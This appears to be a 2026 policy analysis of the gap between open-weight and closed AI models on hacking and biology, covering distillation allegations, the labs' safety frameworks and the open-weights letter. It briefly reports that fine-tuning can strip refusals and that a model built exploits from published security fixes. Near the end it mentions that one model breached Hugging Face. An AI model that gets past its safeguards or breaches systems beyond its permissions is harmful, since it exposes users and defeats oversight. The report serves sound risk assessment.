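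Months are also hard to picture as a difference in ability. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) offers a way to convert them, using METR's measurements of how long a task (in human working time) a model can finish half the time. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates a gap of 4.4 months and finds that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

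The best closed model can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can. If the closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the open-weight model can handle tasks of about seven hours.

Mozilla also estimates that the task length for open models doubles every 3.9 months, a rate that would eventually close the gap if it continued. Such extrapolations deserve suspicion. In June 2026, Dborin extended a trend line on one index in *Prediction* and got a gap of zero on 3 December, while Raschka calculated a gap of 93 days for the same day. Dborin's average gap over 18 tests, just under five months, gave a much better idea of what to expect.

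### The estimates for hacking

UK AISI measures the gap in hacking ability separately. Its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, used 70 short tasks and several simulated network attacks. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical job but little security experience, and the hardest normally need an expert with ten years of security experience. The institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

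In October, Barry reported Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by 6-7 months at hacking (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind the estimate. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162, while the leading closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

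Epoch AI's figure is the gap in mid-October, seven weeks after Z.ai published the weights. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so on the day GLM-5.3's weights came out, 28 August, the gap was between four and six months. Measured from release to release, the estimates look like this:

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
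| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | A 32-step network attack | None; it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The same network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 4 to 6 months |
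| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three newer simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

The last row comes from UK AISI's December tests, from which the institute concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July. Even a steady gap is worrying here, because closed models made some of their largest jumps in hacking ability in the spring of 2026. In July the institute could not tell whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps, but K3.1 Pro's results suggest that they did, in about the usual time.

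Raschka's estimate that open-weight models trail by three months in general can't be directly compared with Epoch AI's estimate that they trail by six to seven months at hacking. The two use different tests, dates and open-weight models, since K3.1 Pro came out after the models in Epoch AI's estimate. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on both and found a smaller gap in hacking. The model's general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, while its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 had strong general scores but was far behind in writing exploits. There is therefore no fixed relationship between the two gaps, and a regulator or developer worried about hacking has to test for it directly.

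There is much less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. This is one assessment of one model, but it gives no reason to assume that the gap offers more safety in biology than in hacking.

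### Why the real gap may be longer or shorter

Developers can tune a model to score well on well-known public tests without making it equally good at other work. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers do more of this tuning, so its estimate of a four-month gap may be too low. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro fits this explanation, since the gap was eight months on CAISI's tests and only about two on DeepSeek's own.

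In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspects the same of Kimi K3 and thinks that open-weight models may generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but UK AISI's results offer some support. GLM-5.2 trailed further on the long network attack than on short tasks, though the institute treats that difference as weak evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

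Leaving out closed models that the public can't use also makes the measured gap too short. Raschka measures from the date a closed model becomes publicly available. For Ergo's score, that date was 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. But Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April. If Mythos Preview would have scored at least as high, Ergo was nearly eight months behind on its release day, rather than six.

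Testers can also overestimate the gap if they don't find everything an open-weight model can do. Drawing out a model's full abilities, known as elicitation, takes good prompts, suitable tools and often a lot of trial and error. UK AISI made no special effort to do this for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

The models also differ in price. UK AISI gave each one the same token limit, but a full network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could buy about 70 with V4 Pro. The extra runs won't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step, but they help a lot if it sometimes gets past it.

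### How a hosted model's abilities can reach open weights

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can narrow the gap. The weaker model learns to produce similar answers and picks up some of the stronger model's skill, so its developer has less to work out from scratch. DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1 model into six smaller ones.

Distillation trains one model on another's answers, so it doesn't require the other model's weights. If a lab keeps its weights secret but sells access through an API, another company can still reproduce some of the model's abilities in a model that anyone can download.

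On 8 September 2026, three US agencies (the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) accused six Chinese companies of distilling US models on an "industrial scale". They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies alleged that the companies had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

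China's commerce ministry objected the next day. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* summarises the ministry's earlier response to a similar accusation about Kimi K3. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Both can be true, because a company can distil its own models. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competing ones.

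However, a complete denial is hard to believe. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They show Chinese organisations using American models' output to train domestic ones, though they don't prove every allegation against the six companies.

### How much distillation narrows the gap

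People with better information than the public disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A developer could measure the effect by training the same model with and without the distilled data, but outsiders can't run that comparison.

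In April 2026, a White House memo said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on some benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

Closed developers try to block the most dangerous answers about hacking. If Claude refuses advanced hacking requests, data made from its answers will contain little about advanced hacking. The Decoder uses this reasoning to explain why Kimi K3 is weak at exploits. If this hypothesis is correct, safeguards on a hosted model also limit what competitors can learn from it.

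The protection from restricting access to a model doesn't seem to last long. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at producing complete exploits, even though Anthropic had let only selected organisations use Mythos Preview. The further training that Z.ai and Moonshot gave their own models is a likelier source of that skill than Mythos Preview, from which Z.ai is unlikely to have learned much of it directly.

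Distillation therefore looks more like one factor among several than the main reason, at least for hacking. It may still have helped indirectly, since a company could use a closed model's harmless answers to train its own model in general programming and then develop the hacking skill itself. Blocking dangerous answers would not prevent that, and stopping distillation altogether would probably lengthen the gap without making it permanent.

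### What a few months are worth to defenders

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is the best example of people using the lag between closed and open-weight models. According to Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, selected defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had access to similarly capable models. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

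Uren (2026) argued in a June Lawfare newsletter that progress in open-weight models had made the debate about restricting Mythos moot. Uren was right that the restriction could not keep Mythos's abilities private for long. But "moot" is too strong if it means the delay had no value, because the delay left attackers fewer vulnerabilities to find.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until a developer fixes it and users install the fix. Suppose defenders have a five-month lead, a fix takes one month to write, and users take two more months to install it. Only flaws that defenders find in the first two months are closed in time. With a four-month lead, that window shrinks to one month, and with a three-month lead it disappears. Losing two-fifths of the lead removes all of the protection in this example. Installing fixes a month faster would help as much as another month of delay, and it doesn't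 require any AI company to hold anything back.

The period after a developer publishes a fix can be especially dangerous, because the fix shows attackers where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3 and Firefox. The model built working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Once a good enough model is available to download, a longer gap between open and closed models would not protect users from flaws like these. Mozilla would have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

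The delay before open-weight models catch up also helps little if people can't use the time to fix their software, as with hospitals running very old software and volunteers without access to the restricted model. They benefit only if someone else finds and fixes the flaws in their software.

In biology, governments could use a few months to improve disease surveillance or stockpile protective equipment, but not to develop a vaccine against an unknown pathogen and give it to most of the population.

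## How labs with release rules respond to rivals' open weights

OpenAI's safety framework lets it relax its own safeguards, under certain conditions, after a rival publishes the weights of a model as dangerous as one OpenAI has withheld. There seems to be no public case of a lab using such a rule in response to a Chinese, Mistral or xAI model. But rivals' releases also affect decisions less visibly, because labs compare a new model with what people can already download.

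### What the latest frameworks contain

The main documents are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, introduced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

| Company | Latest version | Most relevant content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | Rules for assessing a model before publishing its weights, and for easing safeguards after a rival's release |
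| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Capability levels for severe risks |
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | An appendix of commitments related to competitors, and regular risk reports |
| Meta | Version 2, April 2026 | Thresholds based on how much a model would help an attacker |

METR also counts Amazon among the companies with a framework. The question affects Amazon directly because it published the weights of its Ergo model.

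OpenAI's framework lists "releasing weights" among the changes that call for a new assessment if they make the existing safety reports out of date. Its evaluators must also estimate the most an attacker could get out of the model, which for a model with public weights means fine-tuning it. OpenAI's approval of a model for its API therefore doesn't automatically cover releasing the weights.

OpenAI has two danger levels, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI may deploy one only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It gives three examples of arguments that would show malicious users can't do severe harm:

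- The model reliably refuses to help them.
- Monitoring catches them in time.
- Only trustworthy people have access.

Publishing the weights rules out the second and third arguments, and fine-tuning can defeat the first. OpenAI says its examples aren't a complete checklist, so it could rely on another safeguard, such as removing dangerous knowledge from the training data. Without one, a High model's weights seem unlikely to pass.

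The framework also uses a fixed date for part of the comparison. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Models that other developers release later don't change that baseline.

Meta also measures a model's "uplift", meaning how much it helps an attacker carry out a threat scenario. Uplift depends on which tools the attacker is assumed to have already. If those tools include the latest open-weight models, a new model can look less dangerous each time another developer publishes a stronger one.

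Anthropic has changed its policy more thoroughly, replacing it with a substantially different version in February 2026. GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also loosened their promises to pause.

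A lab can relax a rule without a clause about rivals by rewriting its framework. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. A clause like OpenAI's at least lets outsiders know in advance what would justify a change.

### When OpenAI may ease its safeguards

OpenAI's clause applies if another frontier developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to "rigorously confirm" first that the risk has really changed. It may then adjust its safeguards in that area if it meets three conditions:

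1. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

According to Fortune (2025), the clause drew criticism when it appeared, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. But the conditions are stricter than a promise to match the competition. The second condition is especially useful because a lab that has to announce a lower standard also has to defend it.

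The third condition works well for a hosted model, since outsiders can compare filters, monitoring and account checks. It works badly for published weights, because anyone who has them can train the refusals away. Suppose OpenAI wanted to publish a model as good at hacking as Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Simple techniques get past GLM-5.3's safeguards, so OpenAI could probably train its model to refuse more reliably and call it "more protective". Once someone removed those refusals, OpenAI's model might be as dangerous as GLM-5.3, even though its release had met the condition.

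OpenAI may already have grounds to invoke the clause over hacking. A model can reach OpenAI's High level by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", and Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown browser flaws and build a working attack. Whether that counts depends on how much of the work GLM-5.3 did alone and how reliably it can do so again.

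OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. It looks at other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and at any public evidence of their safeguards. The framework does not attach the three conditions to this step, so a rival's release could make the committee more willing to approve a model without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered a requirement.

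These rules may not last much longer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or reached the Critical level. In April 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it placed Astra at the Critical level for hacking under the existing framework. According to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working later that month on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is safe. No replacement for the 2025 framework seems to have appeared by early December.

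OpenAI could use the rewrite to settle the question about weights by specifying that refusals count as "more protective" only if they persist after a set amount of fine-tuning meant to remove them.

### The gpt-oss decision

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is the most detailed public example of a lab deciding whether to publish weights. OpenAI trained its own versions of the model to learn what a capable attacker could turn it into. For biology, it trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, it trained the model as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

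OpenAI then compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the High level in both areas. Even after training for harm, gpt-oss did worse than o3, according to OpenAI's paper on the worst-case risks of open-weight models. The paper also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, including Chinese ones such as Kimi K2, and concluded that it might slightly increase the biological ability available for download but would not substantially advance it. Both results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

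Under OpenAI's framework, gpt-oss's position below the High level mattered more than its comparison with Chinese models. The framework requires special safeguards only at the High level, so OpenAI could have published the model even if no Chinese developer had released one. The comparison with Chinese models gave OpenAI another reason to think that publication would do little harm. The decision is therefore a poor example of a lab lowering its standards because of Chinese models, although it does document a lab taking them into account.

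This is better than anything the six developers have disclosed about their own releases. OpenAI had a fixed threshold, tested an altered model against it and reported the outcome. But it didn't say how far ahead of other open-weight models gpt-oss would have had to be for the second comparison to count against publication.

Comparing scores also leaves out how many people can use a model. The larger version of gpt-oss has about 120 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K2, so it needs much less hardware. It also had far more downloads than K2's successor, K2 Thinking. If two models are equally good at something dangerous, the one that more attackers can afford to run adds more risk.

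The choice of test can change the answer as well. In CAISI's tests, gpt-oss beat K2 Thinking on one hacking benchmark and lost to it on another. A developer that wanted to publish a new model could pick whichever test gave the higher baseline. OpenAI's method would be more convincing as a general rule if developers had to name the tests before seeing the scores.

### How one release raises the baseline for the next

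The small steps that a relative rule allows get larger when one developer ignores the rule. In the example below, which uses invented scores, a careful lab tests each model by training it to be harmful, and publishes the model only if the harmful version scores at most five points above the best downloadable model. Its rival publishes everything without testing for danger.

| Round | Best downloadable model | Careful lab's model | Lead | Decision | Rival then publishes |
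|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 52 | 12 | Withhold | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 52 (the same model) | 2 | Publish | 63 |
| 3 | 63 | 66 | 3 | Publish | Nothing yet |

The lab withholds a model in the first round because it is too dangerous, then publishes it in the second, although it is no safer. By the end, the capability available for download has risen from 40 to 66 points, with the lab contributing only 5 points of the increase.

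The careful lab's choice in the second round is understandable, but nobody ever decided that 50 was acceptable. The rival didn't check its model before releasing it, and the careful lab measured that model only after it was public. From then on, the careful lab uses 50 as its safety standard.

A fixed ceiling of 60 would have stopped the lab's last release, but not the rival's. The lab could also refuse to raise its baseline until independent testers examine the rival's model and find the new level tolerable. The drawback is that the lab would sometimes withhold a model that added little risk.

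The comparison is difficult because its result depends on whether the lab also trains the rival's model for harm. If the lab compares a version of its own model trained for harm with the rival's ordinary release, it probably underestimates what attackers can already do, which errs on the side of caution. Training the rival's model for harm too makes the comparison fairer but raises the baseline again.

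Anthropic's risk reports address part of this problem. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a detailed commentary, explains that the company intends to report every three to six months on the overall danger of its models, even where they add little to the risk from other companies' models. In the invented example, a lab that reported only its lead would publish 12, 2 and 3, and the public might think things were improving. Publishing the scores of 52, 52 and 66 would make the growing danger much harder to miss.

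One open-weight release can loosen several rules at once. It raises the baseline for any developer using OpenAI's gpt-oss method, and it can relax the security duty in the EU's Code of Practice.

### Is restraint futile if others publish?

A developer whose model is no better than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro has a good case that withholding it would change little, at least for abilities on which the models are equal. The case is much weaker for the leading labs. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly two to seven months, so a leading lab that published its best weights would give attackers abilities they could not otherwise download for some time.

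The existence of Kimi K3.1 Pro weakens the case for withholding a model that is only as good at hacking. It doesn't make it safer to publish the weights of a better hacking model such as GPT-6 Astra, which can break into a well-secured simulated network that K3.1 Pro never got through.

The futility argument also treats other developers' decisions as fixed. If three labs each publish because they expect the other two to, all three predictions come true, though each lab might have held back if the others had. This matters most among labs that watch each other's releases, as OpenAI's framework requires it to do. It matters less for a developer such as DeepSeek, which has given no sign that its releases depend on American restraint.

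Restraint only buys time, though, so a lab that restricts a model without helping anyone prepare gets much less out of the delay.

### Does withholding weights concentrate power?

A third position is that keeping weights private is itself dangerous, because it leaves a few companies in control of a very powerful technology. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued against such concentrated control in an August essay, as Fortune (2026) reported. The worry is serious because a closed developer can raise prices, refuse customers or change what its model will do, and a user with no alternative has to accept it.

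Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights merely move the concentration of power to whoever has the most computing capacity and chips, according to Fortune (2026). He would rather constrain frontier AI companies with rules, and supports a body like FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbroking firms regulate their own industry.

Amodei is partly right, since hardly anyone can run a model with trillions of parameters at home, and chips still concentrate power. But he underrates how much freedom customers gain when several companies can host the same model. A customer refused by one of the seven providers that offered Kimi K3 on its first day can go to another, which is impossible when a single developer controls all access.

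Competition doesn't always require public weights, however, since several closed developers compete for the same customers. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI also calls competition a way to help "prevent a concentration of power". Open weights add the most where closed developers all refuse the same legitimate work, a complaint security teams have made. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, the benefit of a few more competing hosts would not justify the risk.

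### The open letter of July 2026

The three positions came into public conflict after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the release set off an industry campaign to defend open weights, while the Trump administration was considering measures including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distillation.

On 24 July, 25 organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that Nvidia hosts. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mistral. Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were missing. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, which left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to have declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's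 lonely island* (2026). Amazon appears on the longer list Microsoft published. By 2 August, Willison put the number of signatories at 235.

The letter's signatories asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". They accepted that unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models were a real concern, but wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies rather than broad limits on techniques such as distillation. The letter appeared four days after reports of a renewed push to ban Chinese models, but it did not directly mention China, Moonshot or DeepSeek, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out.

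Amodei answered on 27 July in an Anthropic post. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and described those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He instead asked for keeping powerful chips away from authoritarian governments, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

The main safety disagreement is over who benefits when dangerous abilities spread. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter by writing that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity". Amodei worries that biology will strongly favour attackers. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines.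 He wants tests before release to settle such questions.

Both can be right, since Amodei's example concerns pandemics rather than hacking. A government could reject a general ban on open weights and still forbid publishing models that exceed a set limit in biology.

Amodei's proposed duty to test doesn't settle what happens when the result is bad. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 for two weeks and published it on schedule. A legal duty to test would have changed nothing unless the law also set a limit. Amodei's proposal to test closed models too is sensible because it would give regulators comparable results for open and closed models.

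Both sides also have money at stake:

| Company | Commercial interest |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and Dell | Sell hardware to people who run models themselves |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Rent out computing power, whoever made the model |
| Meta and Mistral | Publish or plan to publish weights of their own |
| Google and OpenAI | Depend on closed models but also publish some open ones |
| Anthropic | Sells closed models that compete with cheaper open ones |

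Tom's Hardware wrote that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Meta may be an exception, since it then offered its most advanced model only through its own products and API.

Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though both depend on selling closed models. Their signatures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the letter asked the government not to restrict open weights and did not commit either company to publishing anything.

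Anthropic would benefit from all three of its requests. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would slow its Chinese competitors, and mandatory tests would be easier for a company that already runs them. The requests may still be right, and the tests would also cover Anthropic's own models. But because Anthropic stands to gain, a regulator should want evidence from testers who sell neither chips nor models.

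### Has a rival's release changed a lab's decision?

Among the labs with release rules, Meta is the most likely to be responding to rivals' open weights. In August 2026 it announced a plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Fortune reported that Zuckerberg described the company's commitment to openness as critical to competing with Chinese models from DeepSeek and Moonshot.

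It can't be the whole explanation, because Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April, three months before Kimi K3 appeared, that Meta planned to eventually offer open versions of its next models. Axios' sources said the company first wanted to make sure those versions would not add new levels of safety risk. Stronger Chinese models would make that condition easier to meet, because they raise the level of risk that already exists. That Meta reasoned this way about Muse Spark 1.2 is conjecture.

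For OpenAI, the documented case is gpt-oss, where Chinese models helped justify a release that the company's framework already allowed. OpenAI's clause on rivals dates from April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, but the timing alone doesn't show that R1 prompted it. The clause applies to systems at the High level or above, which R1 had not been shown to reach, and OpenAI could just as easily have written it with Google or xAI in mind.

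Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause while Chinese open-weight models were improving quickly, but those models were not necessarily the reason. Its closest competitors were OpenAI and Google, and worry about falling behind them would have been reason enough to change the policy.

The clearest recent change was toward more caution, in August 2026, when OpenAI added monitoring, introduced safeguards earlier in development and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Axios attributed the changes mainly to OpenAI's own unreleased models, because Astra might have Critical abilities and another model had breached Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, also spoke of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", but he named no other developer, and the remark doesn't connect the new safeguards to any open-weight release.

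There seems to be no comparable evidence linking another lab's release decision to a model from Mistral or xAI. This is unsurprising for xAI, because its published models were old by the time people could download them. Mistral Large 4 is a more plausible influence, but it came out only in late October 2026 and was about as capable as Chinese models already available.

If OpenAI lowers a requirement because of a rival, it must announce the change under its current clause. It would be much harder to detect if the Safety Advisory Group instead gave more weight to the baseline risk in its decision. OpenAI could fix that in the new framework by publishing, for every set of weights it releases, which rival models the group considered and whether it would have approved the release without them.
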